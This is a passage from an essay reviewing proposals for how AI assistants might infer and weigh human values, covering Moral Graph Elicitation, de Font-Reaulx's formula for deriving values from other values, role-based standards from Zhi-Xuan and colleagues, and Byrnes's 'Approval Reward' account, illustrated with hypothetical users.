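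Klingefjord and colleagues tested one such model, called Moral Graph Elicitation. A language model interviewed people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some people who first wanted to quote the Bible to her decided on reflection that she should have the chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether somebody would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. A program used these judgments to work out which values the group considered wisest.

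In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. But people can consider a procedure fair without having given their real reasons. Karl might want revenge but tell the interviewer that he wants respect, because it sounds better.

Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations with AI systems can make it hard to separate what users want from suggestions they have merely accepted. They raise this as an objection to describing values in unstructured text, but it seems to apply to the interviews too. They also say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

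### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things they never have a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, but anyone who knows that he values his health can work it out. He proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference, using this formula:

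value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other things the person values

The difference depends on what the person believes. Suppose Omar would get relief worth 2 from never seeing the spiders, and he believes that sealing the cellar would also remove a 1% chance of a bite as bad as losing 1,000. Sealing it is then worth 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 12 to him.

An ordinary reward function may contain only the total of 12. If the assistant has the separate values, it can predict that once Omar learns the spiders are harmless, sealing the cellar will be worth only 2 to him, which is less than the cost of 5.

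De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should follow the wishes people have or the wishes they would have if their beliefs were accurate. He gives the example of someone who smokes only because they think smoking barely affects their health. Omar's assistant may be able to avoid the dilemma by explaining the facts and asking him again, as long as he believes the explanation.

The formula could also show whether Karl wants revenge for its own sake or to regain respect. If he wants respect, an apology might do just as well. If he wants revenge for its own sake, the formula gives the assistant no reason to refuse. It also doesn't settle whether Dina's wish to be ahead should count, even if it reveals that she mainly wants her friends' admiration.

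De Font-Reaulx supports his proposal with an argument and earlier work in neuroscience, not with a test of a machine that makes these inferences. The machine would also have to infer more from the same behaviour, because each link between two values depends on a belief.

### Standards for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They would not make anyone's preferences the final standard, partly because a person's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. A system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task, while a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

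Under this approach, nobody has to weigh Karl's 6 against Jens's 4. A good assistant might help Karl write a complaint but refuse to spread the story, as a good human secretary would. A car-buying service could help Dina find a better car, but a system that allocates parking permits should ignore her wish to outrank anyone. A system that arranges repairs might get Omar's cellar sealed, while one that provides therapy might help him with his fear.

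Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. One worry is that the people who negotiate the standards have motives like Karl's and Dina's. In an honour culture they might agree that a loyal assistant should help avenge an insult, and high-ranking people might favour standards that protect their rank.

The assistant would still have to infer motives. If Karl asks where Jens lives, the right response depends on whether Karl wants to make peace or take revenge.

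### If vanity and morality share a source

Excluding vanity from people's values would be risky if the drive behind it also made them behave well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes such a drive in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025).

Byrnes calls the drive *Approval Reward*. It makes people feel good when somebody they are paying attention to pays attention back and seems pleased. It extends to imagined observers, so it can affect behaviour in private. In his view, it leads people to seek status and credit, but also to follow social norms, take pride in following them when nobody is watching, and punish people who break them.

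He thinks someone saving for a car usually enjoys the saving itself, because they are proud of the plan and tell their friends about it, even though they may seem to be giving up pleasure now for a reward later. He estimates that about 99% of people have an intrinsic motive to follow and enforce norms, and he thinks this motive does more than checks and balances to keep institutions honest.

Byrnes is concerned with future AI systems that might lack this drive, not with filtering people's inferred values. But if he is right, a machine that ignored every wish for approval might also ignore much of morality. It would ignore Dina's wish to impress her neighbours, and also the pride that keeps a cashier honest in an empty shop.

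Byrnes's account is speculative, since it depends on groups of brain cells whose role he only hypothesises. In the comments on his *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader objected that approval can't explain how people began to enforce norms. If nobody yet expects people to punish dishonesty, punishing a liar won't win anyone's approval.

Byrnes called this good pushback and suggested that anger came first. Two sisters who want different dinners get in each other's way, so one may get angry at the other. Once everybody has learned that people get angry at what they oppose, someone can show an admired friend that they value honesty by getting angry at a liar. On this revised account, a wish for approval is still not enough to explain why people enforce norms.

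*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms for learning, following and enforcing norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the view that people inherit specialised mechanisms of this kind and favours an explanation based on cultural evolution. If people have a motive to follow norms that doesn't depend on approval, then excluding the desire for approval from the motives a machine acts on would leave out less of morality.

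Even if Byrnes is right, a machine can decide which wishes to exclude by what each would do to other people, rather than by the drive behind it. A cashier's pride in being honest harms nobody, but Karl's revenge requires Jens to suffer. An assistant could refuse to spread the story without dismissing Karl's wish for respect, and if it knew he wanted respect, it could help him seek an apology.
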